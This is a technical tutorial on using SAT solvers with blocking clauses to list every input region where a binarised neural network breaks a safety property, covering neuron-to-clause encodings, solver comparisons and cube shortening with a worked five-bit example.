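# Listing every input region where a binarised neural network violates a safety property, by SAT enumeration with blocking clauses

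## What would a complete list of a network's failures be?

A binarised neural network (BNN) is a neural network whose weights and activations take only two values. A processor can replace most of the network's arithmetic with operations on single bits, which saves memory and power, so BNNs are used in small embedded devices (Kim and Luedtke, 2025, *On Integer Programming for the Binarized Neural Network Verification Problem*). A BNN that maps a fixed number of input bits to output bits is also a Boolean function, so a formula of propositional logic can describe it exactly. Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2017), in *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks*, gave the first exact formula of this kind for a deep network. A SAT solver, a program that searches for values that make a Boolean formula true, can then look for an input on which the network breaks a safety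 rule. Each time the solver finds one, the user excludes that input and runs the solver again, until it proves that none is left. The inputs found this way are a complete list of those on which the network breaks the rule.

Such exactness is hard to get for ordinary networks, whose weights are real numbers. Jia and Rinard (2020) point out in *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* that floating-point rounding undermines even verifiers that are exact in theory. Researchers have constructed failures for networks that such a verifier had declared robust. The list holds only for the binarised network. Binarising a real-valued network can remove some of its failures and introduce new ones, so the analysis has to start from the network that will actually run.

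### A neuron as a vote

A BNN neuron counts its input bits, including those with weight +1 when they are 1 and those with weight −1 when they are 0. The neuron outputs 1 if the count reaches its threshold and 0 otherwise. Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025) write this as y ↔ (l1 + … + ln ≥ k), where each l is an input bit or its negation and k is a whole number determined by the trained parameters. Many papers use −1 and +1 instead of 0 and 1, but the difference is only notational. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs.

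Some definitions, including Kim and Luedtke's, also allow a weight of 0, which is equivalent to a missing connection. Pruned networks have many zero weights, which makes them easier to verify.

A network small enough to check by hand will serve as the running example. It has five input bits, x1 to x5, and two hidden neurons with missing connections:

- h1 = [x1 + x2 + x3 ≥ 2]
- h2 = [x3 + x4 + x5 ≥ 2]
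- y = [h1 + h2 ≥ 1]

A condition in square brackets equals 1 if it holds and 0 otherwise. Each hidden neuron takes a majority vote of three bits, and the output y is 1 if either neuron outputs 1.

A safety property combines a condition on the inputs with a condition on the outputs. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) uses a precondition P, which picks out the inputs of interest, and a postcondition Q, which describes the output that must not occur. The violating inputs are all x for which P(x) and Q(N(x)) both hold, where N is the network. In the example, y must be 0 whenever x3 is 0, so P is "x3 = 0" and Q is "y = 1". Here y could be the signal that starts a machine and x3 the sensor that reports a closed guard. The property would then mean that the machine must not start with the guard open.

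Many other questions take the same form. For robustness, P holds for every input that differs from a given one in at most r bits, and Q holds when the class has changed. *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And its Security Applications* (Baluta, Shen and colleagues, 2019) adds fairness, which compares the network's outputs on two inputs that differ only in, say, the recorded gender. It also covers trojan attacks, in which someone has trained the network to give a chosen answer whenever a certain pattern appears in the input. Narodytska and colleagues use the approach to check whether two networks ever give different outputs for the same input.

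The example network breaks its rule. The guard sensor, x3, is an input to both neurons, but each can still fire when x3 is 0. The neuron h1 fires if x1 and x2 are both 1, and h2 fires if x4 and x5 are both 1.

### Clauses, cubes and models

In SAT solving, a variable is either true or false, written here as 1 or 0. A literal is a variable or its negation, such as x1 or ¬x3. A clause joins literals with "or", and a cube joins them with "and". A formula in conjunctive normal form (CNF) is a conjunction of clauses, all of which must hold. A formula in disjunctive normal form (DNF) is a disjunction of cubes, at least one of which must hold. A model is an assignment of truth values to the variables that makes the formula true.

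Both forms can describe the failures of the example:

- CNF: ¬x3 ∧ (x1 ∨ x4) ∧ (x1 ∨ x5) ∧ (x2 ∨ x4) ∧ (x2 ∨ x5)
- DNF: (¬x3 ∧ x1 ∧ x2) ∨ (¬x3 ∧ x4 ∧ x5)

The two formulas are true on exactly the same inputs. Most SAT solvers take CNF, but a reader cannot easily see its models. The DNF shows them directly, because every input that matches one of its cubes is a failure. Möhle, Sebastiani and Biere (2025), in *On enumerating short projected models*, describe listing all models as translating CNF into DNF, and they warn that the DNF can be exponentially longer. For a real network, the CNF also has variables for the hidden neurons, which the finished list leaves out.

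A cube is a region of inputs defined by fixing some input bits and leaving the rest free. Each free bit doubles the number of inputs in the region, so a cube that fixes m of n bits covers 2^(n−m) inputs. With five input bits, for example, the cube (¬x3, x1, x2) fixes three and covers four inputs. A black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 bits, so a cube that fixes 20 pixels covers 2^764 images. That is too many to list one by one, so a complete list for a network of realistic size would have to use cubes with many free bits.

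The example has 32 possible inputs, and seven of them violate the property:

| x1 x2 x3 x4 x5 | h1 | h2 | in (¬x3, x1, x2) | in (¬x3, x4, x5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 1 0 0 0 | 1 | 0 | yes | no |
| 1 1 0 0 1 | 1 | 0 | yes | no |
| 1 1 0 1 0 | 1 | 0 | yes | no |
| 1 1 0 1 1 | 1 | 1 | yes | yes |
| 0 0 0 1 1 | 0 | 1 | no | yes |
| 0 1 0 1 1 | 0 | 1 | no | yes |
| 1 0 0 1 1 | 0 | 1 | no | yes |

Two cubes of four inputs each cover all seven violations, overlapping at the input 11011. A disjoint list, in which no input lies in more than one cube, needs three entries: (¬x3, x1, x2) with four inputs, (¬x3, ¬x1, x4, x5) with two, and (¬x3, x1, ¬x2, x4, x5) with one. It needs at least three because the size of a cube is always a power of two, and 7 is neither a power of two nor a sum of two such powers. The disjoint list gives the number of violations by addition, 4 + 2 + 1. With the overlapping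 list, one has to subtract the shared input, 4 + 4 − 1, and this correction becomes laborious when hundreds of cubes overlap. But the overlapping list is shorter and shows both causes of failure in their simplest form, whereas the third disjoint cube includes all five bits only to avoid overlapping the other two.

### How a solver searches

Most modern SAT solvers use conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL), which Jia and Rinard break down into three steps. The solver first makes a decision by picking a variable and giving it a value. It then applies unit propagation, which makes the last literal of a clause true when all the others are false. When propagation makes some clause false, the solver traces the conflict back to the choices that caused it and adds a learned clause that rules out that combination. Möhle and colleagues give a small example with the clauses (¬a ∨ b), (¬c ∨ d) and (¬b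 ∨ ¬c ∨ ¬d). The solver decides that a is true, and b follows. It then decides that c is true, and d follows, but this makes the last clause false. Since c implies d, b and c can never both be true, so the solver learns (¬b ∨ ¬c). It then undoes the decision on c, and the new clause forces c to be false. The search ends with a model when every variable has a value and no clause is false, or with the answer "unsatisfiable" when a conflict remains and there is no decision left to undo.

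*Dsat* (2026), a paper on a SAT solver for discrete logic, states that the formula already implies every clause a CDCL solver learns. Learning therefore never rules out a violating input. Blocking clauses do remove models, because the user adds them to forbid failures already on the list.

### Finding, counting and listing

Most verification work asks only whether a violating input exists. If none does, there is nothing to count or list. Even this question is hard in the worst case. A neuron with threshold 1 computes "or", and a neuron whose threshold equals the number of its inputs computes "and", so a BNN can encode any CNF formula in two layers. *Some Complexity Results for Robustness Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* (Goyal and Dutta, 2026) uses a construction of this kind to prove that deciding whether any input makes a BNN give a chosen output is NP-complete. A proposed input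 is easy to check by running the network on it, but no known method finds one quickly for every network.

If the answer is yes, it doesn't show how widespread the failures are. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*, imagine two networks that a verifier has declared unsafe. One may fail only in a small area around the reported input, while the other has failures all over. For robustness, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2021) argue in *BDD4BNN* that an input which fools the network almost surely exists somewhere in the region, so its existence means little. This argument is fair for image classifiers but weaker for a rule like the one about the guard, where a single violation may be reason enough to reject the network.

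Counting the violating inputs lets us rank two unsafe networks. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* defines the violation rate as this count divided by the number of inputs that satisfy the precondition. For a toy network with two inputs on a grid of 10,201 points, it finds 8,951 violations, a rate of 87.7 per cent. In the running example, 16 of the 32 inputs satisfy the precondition x3 = 0, and 7 of those violate the property, so the rate is about 44 per cent, although only 22 per cent of all inputs are violations. The rate can be read as a probability of failure only if all inputs are assumed to be equally likely, and sensor readings and photographs seldom are. Counting violations is also harder than finding one. Baluta and colleagues prove that counting them is #P-hard for BNNs, which means at least as hard as counting the satisfying assignments of an arbitrary CNF formula.

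A count of failures doesn't show where they lie. Another network could also have seven violating inputs with x3 = 0, but with no two of them differing in only one bit. No cube with a free bit would then fit inside the failures, so the shortest complete list would have seven entries of one input each, whereas two short entries cover every failure in the running example. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (Clement, Pierro and colleagues, 2026) makes a related observation about controllers with continuous inputs. Isolated violations reveal little about the shape of the failure set, so the paper draws its training examples from whole regions of violations.

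Anyone can expose a wrong entry in the list by running the network on it, but this doesn't reveal missing entries. Completeness depends on the solver's final result, that no violation remains outside the listed cubes, and a programming error could make that result wrong. Yang and colleagues address this risk by having their solver write a proof, which a separate, formally verified program checks. With a limit of 500 seconds for each tool, they certified 124 of 125 BNN robustness queries that have no violating input. The proofs also exposed a bug in how their solver handled neurons.

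### What makes a list a usable map

A list of failures can be correct and still be of no use to anyone. Four tests decide whether it works as a map.

The list must first be complete, meaning that every violating input lies in at least one cube. The coverage of an unfinished list is the share of violating inputs that its cubes contain. In the example, a list with only (¬x3, x1, x2) has a coverage of 4/7. Methods for real-valued networks often aim for less than full coverage. Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2025), in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*, let the user set a target coverage and also accept regions that contain a small share of harmless inputs. In a list for a BNN, every cube contains only violating inputs, and a solver can prove this.

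The length of the list is the number of cubes in it. The same paper criticises an earlier method, built on a single decision tree, because it could produce so many regions that the computer ran out of memory.

A cube is easier to read when it fixes few bits and those bits mean something to a person. An engineer can act on "the guard is open, and x1 and x2 are on". A cube that fixes 300 scattered pixels of an image may be just as correct, but a person would probably learn little from reading it.

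The computing time for the whole list includes at least one successful search for each new cube and a final search to prove that no violations are left, so even the two-cube list in the example needs three calls to the solver. The last call often takes the longest, because the solver can stop at the first violation it finds but must rule out every remaining input to prove that there are none.

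## How is a violation written as a formula over the input bits?

A SAT solver accepts clauses over true-or-false variables, but a trained BNN consists of weight matrices and a few real numbers for each neuron. The encoder therefore reduces every neuron to a threshold on bits, writes the thresholds as clauses, and adds the condition P on the inputs and the condition Q on the output.

### From trained parameters to a threshold

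Narodytska and colleagues describe a BNN as a chain of blocks. In each block, a neuron with inputs x1 to xn, each −1 or +1, carries out three operations:

- Linear layer: s = a1x1 + … + anxn + b, where each weight a is −1 or +1 and b is a real number
- Batch normalisation: z = α(s − μ)/σ + γ
- Sign: the output is +1 if z ≥ 0 and −1 otherwise

Batch normalisation rescales the sums inside a network to make training more stable. The numbers μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of s during training, with σ > 0, and the training procedure learns α and γ. All four are constants once training ends, so the neuron merely compares its weighted sum with a fixed number. If α is positive, solving z ≥ 0 for the sum gives

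a1x1 + … + anxn ≥ T, where T = μ − b − σγ/α.

The sum can now become a count. Let the literal lj be xj if the weight aj is +1, and ¬xj if it is −1. The product ajxj is then +1 when lj is true and −1 when lj is false. If p of the n literals are true, the sum equals p − (n − p), or 2p − n. The neuron outputs 1 exactly when 2p − n ≥ T, and since p is a whole number, this is the same as

l1 + … + ln ≥ k, where k = ⌈(n + T)/2⌉.

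The brackets mean rounding up. The whole number k replaces every real-valued parameter, and rounding doesn't change the result because a count is always a whole number.

A negative α reverses the inequality, so at most m = ⌊(n + T)/2⌋ of the literals may be true. Equivalently, at least k = n − m of their negations must be true, which is again a threshold constraint. If α is 0, the output is 1 when γ ≥ 0 and 0 otherwise, regardless of the inputs.

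*In Search for a SAT-Friendly Binarized Neural Network Architecture* (Narodytska, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with three inputs. The first neuron has weights (1, −1, 1), b = 0, α = 0.1, μ = 1, σ = 1 and γ = 0.1, so T = 1 − 0 − 1 = 0 and k = ⌈3/2⌉ = 2. The neuron becomes y ↔ (x1 + ¬x2 + x3 ≥ 2). The second neuron has weights (−1, −1, 1), μ = −1 and γ = 0.2, with the other values unchanged. Here T = −3 and k = 0, so the neuron fires on every input and the encoder can replace it with a constant.

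The general formulas in both papers need correcting before anyone implements them. The 2017 paper omits the reversal of the inequality for negative α, and the 2020 paper subtracts the number of negative weights from the threshold instead of adding it. With either error, the formula describes a different network, and the solver would correctly list every violation of that network instead of the real one. Comparing the formula with the real network on a few thousand random inputs is a quick check for such errors.

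Floating-point rounding can still make a device's output differ from the formula's. In the second neuron above, the input 110 makes z exactly 0. A device that computes batch normalisation in floating-point arithmetic might get a tiny negative number instead and output 0, where the formula gives 1. This cannot happen if the device stores k and compares counts, which is also faster.

### The choice of a class

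A classifier ends with a block that computes one score per class and picks the class with the highest score. The score of class i is wi = ci1x1 + … + cinxn + qi, again with weights of −1 or +1. The formula doesn't need the scores themselves, only the comparisons between them. When two scores are subtracted, every input with the same weight in both drops out. Suppose the weights differ at m inputs, and at p of these the input favours class i. The difference wi − wj is then 2(2p − m) + qi − qj, and class i scores at least as high as class j exactly when

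p ≥ m/2 + (qj − qi)/4.

Rounding up the right-hand side gives the same kind of threshold constraint as for a neuron. In networks where some weights are zero, some inputs shift the difference by only half as much as others, so Narodytska and colleagues count the literals with the larger effect twice.

With ten classes, a robustness property needs only nine comparisons, one between the correct class and each other class, whereas a full ranking needs 45. To encode a violation, the encoder introduces one bit per comparison, which is true when the other class beats the correct one, and adds a single clause that requires at least one of these bits to be true.

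The formula must specify whether a tied score counts as a violation. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, in *Precise Quantitative Analysis of Binarized Neural Networks*, choose the first class with the highest score, so a rival class wins a tie if it comes earlier in the order and otherwise needs a higher score. Jia and Rinard count an input as a violation only if a rival's score is strictly higher. Most verification studies can ignore this difference, but it affects which inputs belong in a complete list. The formula should follow whatever the deployed program does when scores are equal.

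### Counting with clauses

A threshold constraint, under which y is true exactly when at least k of n literals are true, can be written in CNF without extra variables. For every set of k literals, one clause makes y true if they are all true, and for every set of n − k + 1 literals, another clause makes y false if they are all false. The neuron h1 = [x1 + x2 + x3 ≥ 2] from the running example needs six clauses, but a neuron with 20 inputs and a threshold of 10 needs 352,716.

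Narodytska and colleagues avoid this growth with a sequential counter, which keeps a running total of the true literals. Its auxiliary variable r(i, j) is true exactly when at least j of the first i literals are true. This happens when at least j of the first i − 1 literals are true, or when at least j − 1 of them are true and the i-th literal is also true. The following table gives the conditions and the number of clauses each one takes.

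| Condition | Clauses in general | Clauses for h1 (n = 3, k = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| r(1, 1) ↔ l1 | 2 | 2 |
| r(1, j) is false for j from 2 to k | k − 1 | 1 |
| r(i, 1) ↔ li ∨ r(i−1, 1) | 3(n − 1) | 6 |
| r(i, j) ↔ (li ∧ r(i−1, j−1)) ∨ r(i−1, j) | 4(n − 1)(k − 1) | 8 |
| y ↔ r(n, k) | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 4nk − n − 3k + 4 | 19 |

For a neuron with n inputs and threshold k, the counter adds nk auxiliary variables, which is six for h1. This is wasteful for such a small neuron, but with 20 inputs and a threshold of 10 the counter needs only 754 clauses and 200 auxiliary variables.

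The violation formula is the conjunction of P, Q and the counters of all neurons. In the running example, P is the clause ¬x3 and Q is the clause y. With the counters for h1, h2 and y, the formula has 22 variables and 47 clauses. A precondition can also be a threshold constraint. Zhang and colleagues use one to express a Hamming ball, the set of inputs that differ from a given input in at most r bits. For the input 11100 and r = 2, at least three of the five bits must keep their value, so P is x1 + x2 + x3 + ¬x4 + ¬x5 ≥ 3.

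### Why the inner variables do no harm

In the example, five of the 22 variables are input bits, and they determine the other 17. The solver therefore can't return the same violating input several times with different inner values. Once l1 has a value, the clauses fix the first row of the counter, each row fixes the next, and the last entry fixes the neuron's output. The outputs of one layer are the literals of the next, so the input bits determine the values in every later layer too. Once the input bits are set, unit propagation computes all these values without the solver making any decisions.

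Every violating input therefore has exactly one completion, and every other input has none. The example's 22 variables allow 4,194,304 assignments, of which seven are models, one for each violating input in the previous section's table. Dropping the inner values from a model (projection onto the inputs) loses no information, and the number of models equals the number of violating inputs.

The argument depends on the equivalences in the table. Some encodings use fewer clauses by keeping only one direction of each equivalence, such as "if r(i, j) is true, then at least j literals are true". This is enough to decide whether a violation exists when the formula only ever requires the count to be high. But some auxiliary variables can then be either true or false for the same input, so a program that counts or lists full models would include that input more than once.

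A second benefit is that reversing only Q, while keeping P and the network as they are, gives the inputs that satisfy both P and the property. In the example, replacing the clause y with ¬y gives a formula with nine models, which are the nine inputs with the guard open on which the machine stays off. Negating the whole violation formula would instead admit all 4,194,297 assignments that do not satisfy it, nearly all of which contain inner values that the network could never compute. Widening a violating input into a region relies on the formula with Q reversed.

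### How large the formulas become

The product nk is large in image networks. A neuron that reads 784 pixels and has a threshold of 392 needs 307,328 auxiliary variables and about 1.2 million clauses. A first layer with 200 such neurons would need more than 61 million auxiliary variables.

The published formulas are smaller. Narodytska and colleagues encoded networks with 784 inputs and four hidden layers of 200, 100, 100 and 100 neurons. Their formulas had about 1.4 million variables and 5 million clauses on average, and the largest had about 3 million variables and 12 million clauses. The queries allowed each pixel to change by at most five grey levels, and the network first turned each pixel into a single bit. Most of these bits probably could not change, which would have made most of the first layer's counters unnecessary. Listing failures over the whole input space leaves every pixel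 free, so the formula does not shrink in this way.

A cardinality network counts more compactly by sorting the literals instead of adding them up one by one. Jia and Rinard note that its size grows in proportion to n log²k instead of nk. Making the neural network sparser shrinks the formula far more. In 2020, Narodytska and colleagues started with a larger network of 623,000 weights, whose formulas mostly exceeded their 10-gigabyte memory limit. They then trained versions that set small weights to 0, leaving between 20,000 and 41,000 connections. The formulas shrank to between 8,000 and 63,000 variables for input changes of up to five grey levels. Accuracy on handwritten digits fell from 96.5 per cent to between 95.2 and 96.4 per cent, but it rose on the two other image sets.

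Some of these versions were also trained to keep neurons' outputs constant under small changes to the input. The encoder can replace such a neuron with a constant, and on average this was possible for about 40 per cent of neurons. But making a network easier to verify can also make it less robust. In one comparison on handwritten digits, the number of images that an attacker could get misclassified rose from 13 to 43 out of 100 after the extra training. These training methods also don't help someone who has to examine a network without retraining it.

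### Neurons without clauses

The clauses of a counter only spell out a constraint that fits on one line, so a solver can save a great deal of memory by storing the line itself. Jia and Rinard built such a solver in 2020 by extending MiniSat, a compact and widely used SAT solver. For each neuron, their program keeps track of how many literals are true and how many are false. With the neuron in the form y ↔ (l1 + … + ln ≥ k), it can draw four kinds of conclusion:

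| Already known | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| k literals are true | y is true |
| n − k + 1 literals are false | y is false |
| y is true and n − k literals are false | all other literals are true |
| y is false and k − 1 literals are true | all other literals are false |

In the running example, the precondition makes x3 false. If the solver's next decision sets h1 to true, then n − k = 1 literal of h1 is already false, so the third rule forces x1 and x2 to be true. The rest of the CDCL search works as before. When conflict analysis requires the reason for a conclusion, the solver creates an ordinary clause at that point, such as (x3 ∨ ¬h1 ∨ x1) for x1.

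Native constraints let the solver draw each conclusion with less computation, but the network itself still limits what it can conclude, because a neuron's inputs barely restrict one another while its output is unknown. Narodytska and colleagues illustrate this with a neuron that has three inputs and a threshold of 2. If one input literal is false, the other two must be true when the output has to be 1, but nothing follows about them while the output is unknown. Most neurons in a formula are hidden and have no prescribed output, so the solver often makes many decisions before it reaches a conflict.

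Even so, on a digit classifier with 18,000 non-zero weights, Jia and Rinard found their solver several orders of magnitude faster than the alternatives they tried, including the original MiniSat with two different CNF encodings and a solver that works directly with linear inequalities. In more recent work, the native solver of Yang and colleagues answered all 125 of their queries that had no violating input, while a leading CNF solver answered 77 under the same time limit.

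### What one answer costs

Integer programming is the main competitor of SAT solving for such queries. An integer program consists of linear inequalities over whole-number variables and a quantity to maximise, and two inequalities are enough for each neuron. For h1 they are

x1 + x2 + x3 ≥ 2h1 and x1 + x2 + x3 ≤ 1 + 2h1.

When h1 = 1, the first inequality requires at least two true inputs, and when h1 = 0, the second requires at most one. To check robustness, the program maximises the score of a wrong class minus the score of the correct class. If the maximum is zero or less, no violating input exists.

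Solvers for integer programs begin with a relaxed problem, in which variables may take fractional values. The inputs 1, 0, 0 with h1 = 0.5 satisfy both inequalities, although h1 must be 0 or 1 in the real network. In a deep network these fractions accumulate, and the relaxed problem greatly overestimates how far a wrong class's score can exceed the correct one's. Early comparisons favoured SAT partly for this reason. In 2017 Narodytska and colleagues gave each method 300 seconds for each of 200 digit images, where a pixel could change by one grey level. The SAT solver settled 180 cases and the integer program 130.

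They also tried a search that uses the formula's layered structure. One solver generates possible outputs for the first block, and another checks whether the remaining blocks can produce a violation from them. If not, the first solver excludes every set of outputs that contains the combination of values responsible. This search settled 171 cases on the same images, fewer than the plain SAT solver, but on a set of rotated digits it settled 197 and the plain solver 179.

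Kim and Luedtke substantially improved the integer program in 2025. Before the main search, their method goes through the network layer by layer, looking for neurons whose output cannot change within the region under examination. It then looks for pairs of neurons that cannot produce some combination of outputs, for example two that never fire together. Each check involves only one layer, so it takes fairly little computation, and each success removes fractional solutions from the relaxed problem.

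The method was tested on nine digit classifiers with two to four hidden layers. The largest had hidden layers of 500, 300, 200 and 100 neurons. Each network was tested on ten images, one per digit, and the size of the permitted change was varied to find hard cases. Each query had a time limit of one hour on a desktop computer. Over 445 queries, the geometric mean time fell from 211.7 seconds to 25.5 seconds, counting unsolved queries as one hour, and the number of solved queries rose from 376 to 431. The geometric mean gives less weight to a few very slow cases than an ordinary average does. On the largest network, it fell from about 20 minutes to 68 seconds.

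Kim and Luedtke compared integer programs only with each other, so their results don't show whether a native SAT solver would be faster. The input regions they searched were also small. For the largest network, their method could guarantee the correct class up to an average total change of 3.9, where turning one pixel from black to white counts as 1. At 25 seconds per search, listing 1,000 failure regions would take about seven hours. Each search would probably be slower over the whole input space, because far fewer neurons keep a constant output there.

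### Grey levels and wider numbers

So far every input has been a single bit, but cameras and sensors produce numbers. The simplest way to convert them is a first layer that compares each number with a threshold and outputs one bit. Narodytska and colleagues did this in both of their studies, and in the first it reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point. A cube over these bits is easy to translate back, since each fixed bit means that a pixel's value lies above or below its threshold. If a query limits how much a pixel's value may change and the whole permitted range lies on one side of the threshold, the bit is constant.

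To keep more of the information, Jia and Rinard round each input to a limited number of levels and use a thermometer encoding. An input with levels from 0 to 10 gets ten bits, t1 to t10, and its value is the number of bits that are true. Extra clauses force the true bits to come first, so level 3 is always 1110000000. Without these clauses, level 3 would have 120 bit patterns, and the solver could report the same failure 120 times. All ten bits enter a neuron with the same weight, so the neuron is still a threshold constraint, with more literals.

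Thermometer bits also make regions easy to read. A cube that fixes t3 to true and t7 to false restricts the value to between 3 and 6. But an image with 784 pixels and 256 levels per pixel would need 199,920 thermometer bits. Ordinary binary numbers need only eight bits per pixel, but these bits carry different weights, from 1 to 128, so the neuron has to add numbers instead of counting literals. Binary cubes can also be hard to interpret. For example, fixing only a pixel's lowest bit to true selects all odd grey levels.

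Networks whose weights and activations have several bits, such as four or eight, require this kind of arithmetic throughout. Zhang and colleagues point to encodings in the language of SMT solvers, which extend SAT solving with theories of numbers and other data types. In the theory of bit vectors, a number is a row of bits, and the solver usually translates each operation into clauses that describe a circuit of logic gates. To add two numbers, it starts at the lowest bit and, at each position, combines two bits with the carry from the position before. Each position takes two new variables and 14 clauses. The new carry is the majority vote of the three bits, the same function as h1. Multiplying by a fixed weight amounts to shifting and adding.

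The inputs still determine every inner bit if the formula reproduces the hardware's rounding and overflow. Each violating input therefore still has exactly one satisfying assignment of the inner bits, and the same enumeration applies in principle. But a neuron with hundreds of inputs now needs hundreds of multi-bit additions, and in 2017 Narodytska and colleagues expected scaling to such networks to be even harder than scaling to binarised ones.

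## How is one violating input widened into a region?

A SAT solver returns a violating input with a value for every bit, but usually only some of the bits cause the failure. In the running example, the input 11011 breaks the rule about the guard whatever the values of x4 and x5, because x1 and x2 alone make h1 fire. Shortening removes literals like x4 and x5. The cube that remains, here (¬x3, x1, x2), contains only violating inputs.

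### When some of the bits are enough

Möhle and colleagues distinguish two ways that a partial assignment, which gives values to only some of the variables, can make a formula true. It evaluates the formula to true if inserting the known values and simplifying constants leaves "true". It entails the formula if the formula is true for every choice of the remaining variables. Evaluation implies entailment, but the reverse can fail. For example, setting a to true in (a ∧ b) ∨ (a ∧ ¬b) leaves b ∨ ¬b, which is true for both values of b but can't be reduced to "true" by simplifying constants.

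In a BNN, this happens when two hidden neurons read the same bit with opposite signs:

- g1 = [a + b ≥ 2]
- g2 = [a + ¬b ≥ 2]
- y = [g1 + g2 ≥ 1]

If a is 1, then g1 fires when b is 1 and g2 fires when b is 0, so y is always 1. But a program that runs the network forward with b marked as unknown gets "unknown" for g1 and g2, and therefore for y, so it keeps b. *Entailing Generalization Boosts Enumeration* (Fried, Nadel and colleagues, 2024) uses a logic circuit with the same structure to show what forward simulation misses. Dense BNN layers probably contain many such pairs, since every weight is either +1 or −1 and two neurons will rarely have all the same weights.

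Evaluation can be checked in polynomial time, whereas checking entailment is co-NP-complete, as hard in the worst case as proving a formula unsatisfiable. Sebastiani (2025), in *Entailment vs. Verification for Partial-assignment Satisfiability and Enumeration*, shows that the two tests agree on ordinary CNF formulas but can differ when some variables aren't part of the answer. A violation formula has many such variables, which represent the hidden neurons and counters.

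Ignoring this difference can make shortening useless. One simple method keeps just enough literals of the model to make every clause true, including the clauses of hidden neurons that play no part in the failure. For the input 11011, x3 is 0 and h2 is 1, so only x4 can make (x3 ∨ x4 ∨ ¬h2) true, and only x5 can make (x3 ∨ x5 ∨ ¬h2) true. The clauses of h1 require x1 and x2 in the same way, and P requires ¬x3. The method therefore removes none of the five literals, although two are unnecessary.

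Yu, Subramanyan and colleagues (2014), in *All-SAT using Minimal Blocking Clauses*, found this problem in formulas that describe circuits, where their cubes kept all but a few of the input variables. Their shortening methods listed every model for ten of 115 formulas from a 2012 solver competition, no more than a method that listed each model separately. The same methods worked well on random formulas, which have no inner variables.

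### Shortening by contradiction

Möhle and colleagues shorten a model to a subset of its literals that still contradicts the formula's negation. They write the negation in CNF and assume all the model's literals. This must give a contradiction, since no assignment satisfies both a formula and its negation. Conflict analysis then traces the contradiction back to the assumed literals that caused it, and the method drops the rest.

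Their example is the formula (a ∨ b) ∧ (c ∨ d) with the model in which all four variables are true. The negation is true when a and b are both false or when c and d are both false. In CNF, an auxiliary variable t1 stands for "a and b are false", t2 stands for "c and d are false", and the clause (t1 ∨ t2) requires at least one of them. The solver proceeds as follows:

1. It assumes a, b, c and d.
2. The clause (¬t1 ∨ ¬a) forces t1 to be false, and (¬t2 ∨ ¬c) forces t2 to be false.
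3. The clause (t1 ∨ t2) is now false, which is the contradiction.
4. The solver combines (t1 ∨ t2) with (¬t2 ∨ ¬c) to get (t1 ∨ ¬c), and combines this with (¬t1 ∨ ¬a) to get (¬a ∨ ¬c).

Step 4 uses resolution, a rule that merges two clauses containing opposite literals of a variable and drops that variable. The final clause means that the negation is false whenever a and c are both true. The original formula is then true for any values of b and d, so the shortened cube is (a, c). It covers four of the formula's nine models.

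For a BNN, the negated formula describes the harmless inputs, which either satisfy the property or lie outside P. The clauses of the network stay the same. In the running example, the single clause (x3 ∨ ¬y) replaces the two clauses ¬x3 and y. Starting from the input 11011, the solver reaches a contradiction in three steps:

1. Since x3 is false, the new clause forces y to be false.
2. Since x1 and x2 are true, h1 reaches its threshold and must be true.
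3. Since h1 is true, y must be true, which contradicts step 1.

The steps use only ¬x3, x1 and x2, so the solver drops x4 and x5. If it had checked h2 before h1, it would have found the cube (¬x3, x4, x5) instead.

The new clause also covers inputs outside P, which keeps inputs that don't violate the property out of the region. If the formula kept ¬x3 as a separate clause and only changed y to ¬y, the contradiction would no longer depend on ¬x3 from the assumptions. The solver would return (x1, x2), which covers eight inputs, but four of them are not violations because the guard is closed and the machine is allowed to start. If P only fixes some bits, another option is to keep P in the formula, reverse only Q, and add the fixed bits back to the cube afterwards.

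This kind of shortening is fast because the assumed literals include every input bit, so unit propagation alone reaches the contradiction. This takes about as much work as running the network once and tracing the result back. Two earlier methods from the same research group needed more computation. One searched the formula and its negation at the same time, and the other checked for entailment before every decision.

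Fried and colleagues tested the idea in HALL, an open-source program that lists the inputs for which a circuit outputs 1. They had used forward simulation to shorten inputs. Replacing it with contradictions made HALL substantially faster and its lists shorter, and combining both methods worked best. The entries in a list may overlap. To make them disjoint, the user also has to update the negated formula with each new blocking clause.

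### The literals that remain

Using the contradiction can produce cubes that forward simulation misses. One example is the input a = 1, b = 1 in the network with g1 and g2. The negated formula requires y to be false, which forces g1 and g2 to be false. If the solver assumes a, g1 can stay false only if b is false, and g2 only if b is true. This contradiction uses only the assumption a, so the cube is (a), which is the best possible result.

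But if the solver assumes b first, g1 can stay false only if a is false, which contradicts the assumption that a is true. This contradiction uses both literals, so the solver returns (a, b), although a alone would be enough. The cube is still correct because every input in it is a violation, but it covers fewer inputs than the cube (a) would. Neither Möhle and colleagues nor Fried and colleagues guarantee a minimal set of literals.

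A simple loop removes the unnecessary literals from the cube. It drops each literal in turn and uses a solver to check whether the larger cube contains a harmless input. If it does, the loop puts the literal back. *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2018) applies this loop to neural networks. The following table shows the loop for the full input 11011.

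| Literal left out | Cube to check | Harmless input in it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | (x2, ¬x3, x4, x5) | none | remove x1 |
| x2 | (¬x3, x4, x5) | none | remove x2 |
| ¬x3 | (x4, x5) | 00111 | keep ¬x3 |
| x4 | (¬x3, x5) | 00001 | keep x4 |
| x5 | (¬x3, x4) | 00010 | keep x5 |

The result is the prime cube (¬x3, x4, x5). Trying to drop the literals in the opposite order would give (¬x3, x1, x2). One pass is enough because the cube only grows during the loop, so if dropping a literal admits a non-violating input, dropping it later would admit the same input.

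The loop needs one solver call per literal, and each call is a verification query about all inputs in a region. At 25 seconds per query, as in Kim and Luedtke's method, 784 queries would take more than five hours for a single cube. The actual time could be quite different, because the first queries have very few free bits and should be easy, while the last ones may cover most of the input space.

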